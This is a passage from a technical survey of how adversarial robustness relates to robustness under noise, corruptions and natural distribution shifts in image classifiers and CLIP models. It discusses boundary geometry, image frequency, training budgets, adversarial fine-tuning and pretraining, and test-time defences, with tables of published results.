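Discouraging networks from using backgrounds slightly improved both robustness to attack and ordinary accuracy on all three datasets. If dropping a cue generally made a network easier to attack, robust accuracy should have fallen. The improvement was larger when the map separating object from background came from a segmentation model, which traces objects more precisely. With that map, DHAT reached 56.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and 85.7% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. This supports the idea that separating the object from the background matters, although the segmentation model also adds information from its own training data.

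DHAT is still an incomplete test of the proposal. Both methods use adversarial training, which limits how much the network can depend on an easily attacked cue. Without it, a network could stop relying on the background and rely instead on fine texture, which is easier to attack. The accuracy figures are also for test images from the usual source, not shifted ones.

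## How noise, image frequency and distance to the decision boundary connect the two

The two kinds of robustness are most closely linked for random noise, such as the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. If the decision boundary is flat near an image, the share of noisy copies that a classifier gets wrong determines the L2 distance from the image to the nearest adversarial example. Training that moves the boundary away from the images should therefore help against both noise and L2 attacks. The link is less exact for blur and other damage to fine detail. It fails for fog and low contrast, which adversarially trained networks usually handle worse than standard ones.

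### From errors under noise to the nearest adversarial example

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from an image that the classifier gets right and add Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel value by an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the boundary is a flat surface at L2 distance $d$ from the image. Noise $v$ causes an error only if it carries the image at least $d$ towards the boundary. Let $u$ be the direction that leads straight to the boundary, scaled to length 1. The movement in that direction is $u \cdot v$, a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, and its variance is

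$$\sigma^2 \sum_i u_i^2 = \sigma^2$$

The number of pixels has dropped out. The error rate under noise, $\mu$, is therefore the probability that a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$ exceeds $d$:

$$\mu = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right) \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

$\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $t$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, an error rate of 1% under noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ corresponds to a boundary about 0.23 away.

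The noise is much longer than that. Its typical L2 length is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. At $\sigma = 0.1$, this is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and 38.8 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, which has 150,528. For the larger image, an attacker who knows the right direction needs a change about 167 times shorter than the noise. The table applies the formula to other error rates at the same $\sigma$.

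| Error rate under noise | Distance to the boundary | Noise length ÷ distance, CIFAR-10 | Noise length ÷ distance, 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 | 303 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 | 167 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 | 126 |
| 3 in 10 million | 0.50 | 11 | 78 |

A classifier with a flat boundary can withstand the usual L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 only if it misclassifies no more than about three in ten million noisy copies of an image. Training on noise leaves a much higher error rate. When Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise of $\sigma = 0.15$, it labelled 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. If every test image had that 22.5% error rate, a flat boundary would be about 0.11 away from each one. Noise training can therefore move the boundary outwards and still leave robust accuracy near zero at the usual budgets.

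The formula fixes only the L2 distance to the boundary. For a flat boundary, the L-infinity distance also depends on how the classifier spreads its weights over the pixels. With a 1% error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$ and a 224 by 224 image, the L-infinity distance is about 0.15/255 if all pixels have equal weight and 59/255 if one pixel has all the weight. Two classifiers with identical accuracy under noise can therefore differ greatly in their robustness to L-infinity attacks.

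### What changes when the boundary is curved

The decision boundaries of real networks are not flat everywhere. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show slices through the image space of one network in which the boundary near an image is almost flat in some directions and highly curved in others. The formula can therefore give a value that is too high or too low.

A boundary could curve around an image. If it formed a sphere of radius 5.54 around a CIFAR-10 image, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ would cause errors about half the time. The flat formula would then put the boundary at distance zero, even though the nearest error would be 5.54 away. Alternatively, the region of errors could have a thin spike that ends just short of the image. Random noise would almost never hit the spike, but an attacker could find it.

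Ford and colleagues therefore tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest misclassified point in L2 distance. For most images, the two measurements were related roughly as the formula predicts for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, because its boundaries were farther away than its accuracy under noise implied. Noise training and adversarial training each increased both the tolerated noise and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training had more effect on the tolerated noise and adversarial training had more effect on the distance.

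Single images can fit the formula less well. Adding noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ to one ImageNet photograph of a panda produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of copies. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, PGD found an error at 0.024. If the boundary were flat at that distance, 38% of noisy copies would be misclassified, so either noise produces other wrong labels much more often than "miniature poodle" or the boundary is curved there.

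Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975, to bound the distance from noisy images to the nearest error without assuming a flat boundary. If noise causes errors with probability $\mu$ below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. For a classifier that fails on 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of them lie within 0.23 of an error. The theorem does not bound the distance from the original, noise-free image to the nearest error, which is the distance that an ordinary attack exploits.

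MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is a clear exception to the empirical pattern. An L-infinity adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues withstands small attacks, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for a standard network. When random pixels were turned black or white, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the standard network. The adversarially trained network evidently learned to round pixel values to black or white, which completely removes small changes but does not help with large ones.

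The link is also useful for checking defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had appeared robust only because they made gradients useless to the attack, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Adding noise doesn't require gradients, so a defence cannot pass this test by obscuring them.

### Fine detail and broad gradients

Adversarial training does not help against every corruption, and one proposed explanation involves image frequency. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across the image, as in a sky that brightens towards the horizon, while high-frequency patterns change within a few pixels, as in fur and sharp edges.

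Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, classify a corruption by the difference between the corrupted image $C(X)$ and the original $X$. They measure the share of this difference in the high frequencies:

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

where $H$ removes everything except the high frequencies. Gaussian noise has equal strength at all frequencies, so it contains far more high-frequency energy than a natural image does. Blur mostly removes high frequencies. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change low ones.

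Yin and colleagues tested which frequencies networks are sensitive to by adding one wave pattern at a time, with an L2 norm of 4, to CIFAR-10 images. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The network trained on noise and the one trained on adversarial examples were both much more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest. When the images instead had random noise of norm 8 confined to the very lowest frequencies, the standard network's error rate was less than half that of the other two.

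The next table gives their percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the corruption benchmark, averaged over five corruption strengths. The adversarially trained network is evidently the public one from Mądry and colleagues, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The last network had standard training, but a filter removed high frequencies from its input.

| Corruption | Standard | Noise training | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
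|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 60.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 87.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 89.3 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 91.6 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 86.1 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 90.0 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 |
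| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 83.0 |

Two common ways of summarizing the same accuracies give opposite results for adversarial training. It raised average accuracy by 3.7 points, but it made the network 8% worse on the summary that divides its error on each corruption by the standard network's error. Much of the difference comes from the brightness corruption. The standard network makes few errors on it, so the drop in accuracy from 94.9% to 87.1% with adversarial training multiplies the error by about 2.6.

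The loss on contrast is also less certain than the loss on fog. In the table it is 5.3 points, smaller than the 9-point loss on unmodified images. Ford and colleagues found a loss of 15.2 points when they compared the same public network with a different standard network, which averaged 92.2% on contrast. At the greatest corruption strength, they found that accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3%.

On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues tested noise training but not adversarial training. Noise training raised accuracy from 44.9% to 69.6% under Gaussian noise, but lowered it from 57.2% to 47.4% under fog and from 44.5% to 35.8% under low contrast. Yin and colleagues applied these corruptions to images in memory, whereas the published ImageNet-C files were also JPEG-compressed. For a network that Ford and colleagues trained on noise, average accuracy under fog fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on images corrupted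 in memory, but only from 52.4% to 52.3% on the published files. Compression adds subtle high-frequency artefacts, and the noise-trained network's greater tolerance of these probably offsets the harm from fog.

### Where the frequency account fails

Frequency alone does not explain whether training on noise helps with fog, a low-frequency corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns, but its accuracy under real fog fell at every strength, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the lowest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest. The researchers suggest that because natural images concentrate most of their energy in low frequencies, a network can learn to ignore fine detail much more easily than broad patterns.

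A model can also be robust to high-frequency corruptions without being robust to attack. In the table above, standard training with a low-pass filter beats adversarial training on average, and by seven points or more on glass blur and Gaussian blur. But an attacker can still use the frequencies the filter leaves in, which Yin and colleagues say is why JPEG compression failed as a defence.

Their analysis of PGD attacks found that the changes made to fool a standard network were spread over all frequencies, while those made to fool an adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found a similar shift in newer architectures by replacing parts of an ordinary image's frequency spectrum with the same parts from its attacked version. Most of the damage to standard models came from middle and high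 frequencies, while most of the damage to adversarially trained models came from low and middle frequencies. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), which tested vision-language models rather than classifiers, PGD attacks at 8/255 succeeded 79% of the time with low frequencies alone and 82% with high frequencies alone.

Other recent results weaken the idea that a general preference for low frequencies makes networks robust:

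- *Frequency Regularization* (2025) found that a penalty on large weights made networks rely more on low frequencies. Accuracy at low resolution improved, but accuracy under Gaussian noise fell faster than without the penalty, the opposite of what noise training does.
- *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to respond more to low frequencies. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose only from 68.33% to 68.60%, and ordinary accuracy fell by 0.6 points.
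- *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that light fog cut a ResNet-50's accuracy by up to 70% on tasks where texture determines the label. Removing low frequencies from the images improved accuracy under fog by up to 40%.

The last result fits the original account well, because a network that relies on low frequencies should suffer when fog changes them. But it also shows that standard training alone can produce this reliance, depending on the task. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) took the Fourier transform of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels and found, more generally, that the frequencies a network was sensitive to depended on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. This may explain why classifiers in work cited by Modas were more sensitive to low frequencies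 than to high ones, while the standard CIFAR-10 network of Yin and colleagues was least sensitive to the lowest.

A network's "frequency bias" can mean either the frequencies it uses or the frequencies whose disturbance it tolerates, and these are nearly opposite. *FastDINOv2* (2025) trained Vision Transformers without labels, starting with low-frequency versions of the images, and reports greater robustness to brightness, contrast, fog and frost. It attributes this robustness to a high-frequency bias in one passage, and in another says the same curriculum induces a low-frequency bias.

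### The best attack budget for corruptions

Much of the disagreement about adversarial training and corruptions comes from the perturbation budget used in training. Rusak, Schott and colleagues found in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) that L-infinity adversarial training could greatly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially under fog and low contrast. This conflicts with the average gain that Ford and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10-C. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021) that such comparisons used public models with budgets chosen for robustness to attacks. They instead trained their own networks over a range of budgets.

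For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C, average accuracy was about 74.5% after standard training, 82.7% after adversarial training at an L-infinity budget of 1/255, and 73.8% at 8/255. With L2 training, the best budget was 0.1. The best L-infinity and L2 budgets for corruptions were one-eighth and one-fifth, respectively, of those researchers usually use to train and test for attacks. Accuracies for different L2 training budgets are below, in per cent.

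| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Impulse noise | 51.5 | 58.7 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 78.1 | 79.7 | 75.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Defocus blur | 83.8 | 84.5 | 86.2 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 83.7 | 78.6 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
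| Frost | 80.6 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 59.3 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Adversarial training helps most consistently on noise, glass blur and JPEG compression, where accuracy stays above the standard network's even at a budget of 1. It improves accuracy on milder blur and frost only at small budgets. It reduces accuracy on fog and low contrast at every budget, and on brightness changes by much less. The gain on frost doesn't fit the frequency explanation, since researchers usually class frost as a low-frequency corruption, like fog.

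The flat-boundary formula shows why a training budget of 0.1 can help against noise that is about 50 times as long. If the boundary is 0.05 from an image, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ causes errors 31% of the time. Moving the boundary to 0.15 cuts this to 7%. Larger budgets move the boundary farther but also lower ordinary accuracy, and eventually that loss outweighs the gain. The best budget against attacks also depends on the size of the attack. In Gavrikov and Keuper's ResNet-50 series, a small training budget beat a large one against very small attacks. The best budgets for the two kinds of robustness are therefore similar when the attack is very small and move apart as it grows.

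Robustness to low contrast may conflict with adversarial robustness more directly than through image frequency. If an image keeps only 5% of its contrast, its lightest and darkest pixels are at most 12.75/255 apart. If two such images have the same average brightness, an image halfway between them is within 6.4/255 of both, so no classifier can give them different labels and withstand every attack at 8/255 on both. Adversarial training does not normally attack low-contrast images, but a network that has learned to ignore faint patterns will probably ignore them there too. This can't explain the four-point loss at an L2 budget of 0.01, because that budget is far too small to hide such differences.

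Whether adversarial training lowers accuracy under fog may also depend on the training method. AdvProp keeps separate normalisation statistics for attacked and unmodified images and uses the latter at test time. In the tests of Kireev and colleagues, it reached 88.2% under fog, almost the same as standard training, but still lost nearly eight points under low contrast. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, did better on both. In the tests of Yin and colleagues, a version without its brightness and contrast operations raised accuracy from 90.0% to 94.6% under fog and from 82.3% to 95.3% under low contrast. Neither comparison measured whether the networks resisted attacks.

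Noise training can beat adversarial training on average, but it is more sensitive to its settings. When Kireev and colleagues added noise to every training image, average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 80.5%. When they added it to only half the images in each batch, accuracy was 85.0%. The network trained only on noisy images had adapted to one noise level and had a higher loss at lower levels. In high dimensions, nearly all noise vectors of a given strength have about the same length, so noise training constrains the network only on a thin shell around each image, while adversarial training constrains it in a small ball inside that shell. The comparison with adversarial training favours noise training, though, because the benchmark contains Gaussian noise.

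Small budgets helped only slightly on larger images. On 100 ImageNet classes, even after a search for the best budget, average accuracy under corruption rose from 47.5% to 47.7% with L-infinity training, a gain too small to mean much, and to 48.4% with L2 training. The CIFAR-10 result held for a larger network, a WideResNet, whose accuracy rose from 75.6% to 85.5% with L2 training.

### Why the link stops at backgrounds and viewpoints

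The small-budget networks' gains did not carry over to natural shifts. On the ImageNet classes that Kireev and colleagues used, L2 adversarial training lowered accuracy from 5.9% to 5.5% on ImageNet-A and left it at 33.2% on ImageNet-R. The networks' budgets were chosen for corruptions, and other budgets might give different results.

Noise has no preferred direction, which limits the geometric link between the two kinds of robustness. Noise of length 38.8 in a 224 by 224 image typically moves the image only 0.1 towards a flat boundary, because almost all of the noise is parallel to the boundary. By contrast, if a network has learned that water indicates a waterbird, changing the background from water to grass moves the image in a direction that the network uses to decide.

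Suppose the replacement also has length 38.8 and only 5% of it points towards the boundary. It then moves the image 1.94 towards the boundary, about 19 times as far as typical noise does. Adversarial training that moves the boundary from 0.23 to 0.73 away would reduce errors under noise from 1% to less than one in a trillion, but the new background would still take the image well past the boundary. If the same training made the network rely more on water, an even larger part of the change would point towards the boundary, so accuracy on new backgrounds could fall even as the distance to the boundary grew.

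Frequency does not separate the object from its surroundings either. Grass has fine texture, a lake has broad gradients, and the bird has both. A network that shifts from high to low frequencies could still use the lake to classify the bird. A new viewpoint moves edges, hides some parts of the object and reveals others, which also changes all frequencies. Robustness to this kind of shift depends on which features the network uses, and we can't determine that from its accuracy under noise or its frequency bias.

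## Whether one model can have both kinds of robustness

A single model can be considerably robust to both natural shifts and L-infinity attacks. The clearest example is ΔCLIP. Its developers trained it on captioned web images, which they adversarially perturbed throughout training. ΔCLIP rules out some strong versions of the trade-off. But adversarial training may still reduce robustness to shift when the data and compute stay the same, and nobody has yet run the comparison that would settle this for a model of ΔCLIP's size.

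### CLIP under natural shifts and under attack

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP's image encoder $f$ turns an image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and its text encoder does the same for a caption. Training makes each image's embedding more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions.

Zero-shot classification uses these similarities to label images without any training on labelled examples of the classes. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird". CLIP then computes a score for each class $i$ and returns the class with the highest:

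$$s_i = \frac{f(x) \cdot t_i}{\|f(x)\|\,\|t_i\|}$$

Here $t_i$ is the embedding of the caption for class $i$. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image embedding and $t_i$, so it depends only on their directions. The caption embeddings act as the last layer, so changing the captions changes the decision boundaries without changing the image encoder.

CLIP is far more robust to natural shifts than ImageNet networks with the same ordinary accuracy. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports results for CLIP L/14, whose image encoder is a large Transformer. The table compares these results, as accuracies in per cent, with those of two standard networks from ARES-Bench, the benchmark of Liu and colleagues.

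| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 75.9 | 0.1 | 35.4 | 23.0 | 17.9 |
| Swin-B, standard | 83.4 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 32.4 | 25.5 |
| CLIP L/14, zero-shot | 75.5 | 70.8 | 87.8 | 59.6 | 68.9 |

The two studies may have scored the test sets differently, which could exaggerate the gap between their results, especially on ObjectNet. But the gains on renditions and sketches are far too large for a difference in scoring to explain.

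CLIP has almost no robustness to adversarial attack. A version that takes larger images (336 by 336 pixels) scored 0% on ImageNet and on all five shifted test sets when attacked at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Even at a smaller budget of 1/255, ten steps of PGD cut a less accurate CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 59.7% to 1.2% (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025, *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*).

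CLIP is the clearest case of a model that is highly robust to distribution shift but not to adversarial attack. Standard ImageNet networks also have about zero accuracy under adversarial attack at 4/255, so CLIP is not evidence that one kind of robustness harms the other.

CLIP's advantage also varies with the type of shift. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models on photographs annotated with ten visual factors. After adjusting for overall accuracy, the CLIP models did better on six factors, including texture, shape and colour. They did worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects, and about the same on backgrounds. CLIP models trained on OpenAI's private image collection handled backgrounds and poses better than those trained on LAION, a public collection of web images, but handled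 shape worse.

### What adversarial fine-tuning costs

The cheapest way to make CLIP robust to attack is to continue training its image encoder on attacked images, usually from ImageNet. TeCoA, the first such method, uses the class labels. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, give its objective as

$$\min_{f} \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log \frac{\exp\left(t_y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(t_j \cdot f(x+\delta)\right)}$$

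This is ordinary adversarial training with the caption embeddings as a fixed last layer. FARE, a later method, needs no labels. It trains the new encoder to give an attacked image the embedding that the original encoder $f_0$ gave the unmodified one:

$$\min_{f} \sum_{x} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| f_0(x) - f(x+\delta) \right\|_2^2$$

The next table shows the results of applying both methods to CLIP L/14 at training budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The last column gives ImageNet accuracy under attack at 4/255. The zero in that column is for the version of CLIP that uses larger images.

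| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.5 | 70.8 | 68.9 | 87.8 | 59.6 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.1 | 32.5 | 47.6 | 80.1 | 58.4 | 35.7 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 74.9 | 19.8 | 39.6 | 74.4 | 54.2 | 42.5 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.5 | 40.6 | 53.4 | 85.5 | 59.7 | 17.4 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.8 | 23.7 | 43.9 | 80.2 | 56.7 | 35.4 |

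At the larger budget, 4/255, accuracy on ImageNet-A falls by 51 percentage points with TeCoA and 47 with FARE (Wang and colleagues round these to 50 and 45). On ObjectNet it falls by 29 and 25 points. TeCoA lowers ordinary ImageNet accuracy by less than a point at 4/255 and raises it at 2/255, so ordinary accuracy gives almost no indication of these losses.

Fine-tuning also lowers accuracy on ImageNet-R, whereas adversarial training raised it in 10 of the 11 ARES-Bench pairs. This is probably because the starting models differ. A standard ImageNet network classifies renditions poorly, so a shift from texture towards shape can help it, while CLIP already classifies them well and has more accuracy to lose.

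Wang and colleagues suspect that the encoder overfits to ImageNet, which is small and narrow compared with CLIP's original data. If so, fine-tuning on the same images without attacks should cause some of the loss in accuracy. Xing and colleagues ran this control with TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and measured accuracy on 16 other datasets, including photographs of flowers, cars and food.

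| Fine-tuning (attack budget 1/255) | TinyImageNet | Mean of 16 other datasets | Mean under attack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 61.5 | 2.7 |
| Unmodified images | 77.1 | 55.8 | 2.9 |
| TeCoA | 70.9 | 40.3 | 26.5 |
| FARE | 73.6 | 51.0 | 20.0 |

Accuracy on the other datasets fell 5.7 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 21.3 points after TeCoA. If the effects of the narrow data and the adversarial training simply add up, the narrow data account for about a quarter of TeCoA's drop and the adversarial training for the rest. They may not add up, though, because adversarial training could do more harm on a narrow set of images than on a broad one.

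This control doesn't work for FARE, because with an attack budget of zero the original encoder already minimises the loss and training would change nothing. All of FARE's damage therefore depends on the attacks in some way. The loss also penalises changes to the original embeddings only on the training images, so the encoder's response to the unusual photographs in ImageNet-A can change.

When Xing and colleagues added random noise to unmodified images, the embeddings of adversarially fine-tuned encoders moved orders of magnitude less than the original encoder's. That helps against attacks, but an encoder that responds so weakly to small differences may also miss details that identify an unusual object.

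### Adversarial pretraining on web images

If narrow data cause much of the harm, attacking the model throughout its original training should avoid it. Wang and colleagues did this with DataComp-1B, a very large collection of web images. They first trained a text encoder on unmodified data and froze it. They then trained the image encoder to match each attacked image with its caption, while the attack tried to make it match the wrong one:

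$$\min_{f} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{\mathrm{con}}(x+\delta, \text{captions})$$

where $L_{\mathrm{con}}$ is CLIP's usual contrastive loss. To save compute, they started with small images and weak attacks.

| Stage | Image width in pixels | PGD steps | Budget | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

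The next table compares the resulting model, ΔCLIP, with two models that had no adversarial training: OpenAI's CLIP with 336-pixel images, and OpenCLIP, a public version trained on 400 million LAION images. The last two columns show accuracy under attack at 4/255.

| Test set | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP | ΔCLIP | ΔCLIP, attacked | TeCoA (4/255), attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 72.8 | 74.8 | 60.0 | 42.5 |
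| ImageNetV2 | 70.9 | 65.4 | 66.7 | 49.4 | 30.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5 | 46.5 | 46.1 | 21.6 | 3.0 |
| ObjectNet | 71.7 | 59.9 | 63.3 | 42.9 | 13.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.1 | 84.9 | 91.3 | 81.5 | 41.9 |
| Sketches | 61.0 | 59.6 | 68.3 | 57.4 | 34.3 |

On ImageNet-A, ΔCLIP scores 31 points below OpenAI's 336-pixel model and 25 points below OpenAI's other model. This loss is between a third and a half smaller than the fine-tuned models' loss, depending on which OpenAI model is the baseline. On ObjectNet, ΔCLIP's loss is at least two-thirds smaller than theirs, and on renditions and sketches it beats both OpenAI models.

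Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial pretraining reduces accuracy on unmodified images little or not at all, which is hard to accept from these comparisons. They point out that OpenAI's private data seem to favour ImageNet-A, and OpenCLIP's much lower score supports this, so the 31-point deficit may be due more to the data than to adversarial training. But the good results are also hard to interpret, because ΔCLIP has a larger image encoder than the other models, different training images, partly synthetic captions and an additional captioning loss, any of which could hide a drop in accuracy from adversarial training. The comparisons lack a baseline in which the same model is trained on the same data without attacks.

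The attacks were fairly strong. Wang and colleagues used AutoAttack's two versions of PGD with adaptive step sizes, running each for 100 steps on 1,000 images from each test set. They left out FAB and Square Attack, so the reported accuracies under attack are somewhat looser upper bounds than a full AutoAttack would give. The attacker had complete access to the model, and ΔCLIP, TeCoA and FARE add no separate defence to the trained network that the attack could have missed. These results are therefore more trustworthy than most results for defences that alter the image at test time.

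These results still cover only one norm and one attack budget, and the tests include neither common corruptions nor swapped backgrounds. Web-scale training also doesn't help everywhere. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, ΔCLIP scored 37.8% without an attack, compared with about 62% for OpenAI's models, and 5.0% under attack. TeCoA and FARE, fine-tuned at 4/255, did better than ΔCLIP there under attack but did not do better without one.

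Pretraining also changes what looked like a limit on robust accuracy under shift. Li and colleagues extrapolated from ImageNet models that even a model that resisted every attack on ordinary images would average at most 43% under attack on shifted ones. ΔCLIP resists only some attacks on ordinary images, but it averages 50.6% under attack on the five shifted sets in the table. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because Li and colleagues included common corruptions, but ΔCLIP's results make it doubtful that their ceiling applies to all classifiers.

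### Adversarial examples as extra training data

AdvProp, which did well on ImageNet-R in the comparison by Taori and colleagues, uses attacked images to make networks more accurate on unattacked ones. Xie, Tan and colleagues, who introduced it in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), argue that attacked and unmodified images have different statistics, and that a network should not have to fit both with the same normalisation.

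Batch normalisation rescales each activation $a$ inside a network by the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that activation over a batch of images:

$$\hat{a} = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. If half of the batch consists of attacked images, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ fit neither half well. AdvProp therefore keeps two sets of normalisation layers and shares all the other weights. For each batch, it computes an attack through the auxiliary layers, passes the attacked images through those layers and the unmodified images through the main ones, and updates the network on both losses. At test time the user discards the auxiliary layers, according to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021).

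AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, by 0.7 points on ImageNet, 7.0 on ImageNet-A and 4.8 on Stylized-ImageNet, and improved its ImageNet-C result by 6.5 points.

Training on adversarial examples is therefore compatible with better accuracy under shift. But none of these four test sets contains attacked images, and the deployed network does not use the normalisation layers it used when learning to withstand attacks. Switching layers for each image would require a detector for attacked images, and an attacker could target the detector too.

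The gains also take extra compute. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp needs much more compute than ordinary training, and that a version limited to the ordinary amount, with 15 passes through the data, performed much worse than the full one.

Another approach would be to pretrain a network on 3D reconstruction, which means inferring an object's 3D shape from images. To do this well, the network has to learn features that remain usable when the camera moves. That could help with unusual poses, where CLIP is comparatively weak. There is less reason to expect protection against attacks, because a reconstruction loss averages over natural views and doesn't penalise errors caused by the worst small change to the pixels. Adding attacks to the reconstruction task would more directly test whether one form of pretraining can provide both kinds of robustness.

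### Defences that act at test time

Some researchers leave CLIP's weights unchanged and process each image, or its embedding, before classification. In principle, this avoids the losses from fine-tuning. But an attacker who knows about the extra step can take it into account.

Xing and colleagues noticed that attacked images are unusually stable under small random noise $n$. They measure this by the relative movement of the embedding:

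$$\tau = \frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

If $\tau$ is below 0.2, their defence treats the image as suspicious and runs an attack of its own. It searches for a change of at most 4/255 that moves the embedding as far as possible, which is meant to get it out of the region the attacker pushed it into. If $\tau$ is 0.2 or higher, the defence adds only random noise.

Over 16 datasets, this raised average accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2%, while accuracy on unmodified images fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. This drop was larger on ImageNet. With the stronger settings for attacks at 4/255, accuracy on unmodified ImageNet images fell from 59.7% to 34.0%, and accuracy under attack rose only to 12.7%.

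These results assume an attacker who has CLIP's weights but doesn't know that the user runs a counterattack. Xing and colleagues describe how an informed attacker could include the counterattack in the gradient, but they report no results for such an attack. An attacker might defeat the defence more easily by looking for adversarial images with a $\tau$ above 0.2, for which the defence adds only random noise. In the paper's main test, random noise alone left average accuracy under attack at 3.9%.

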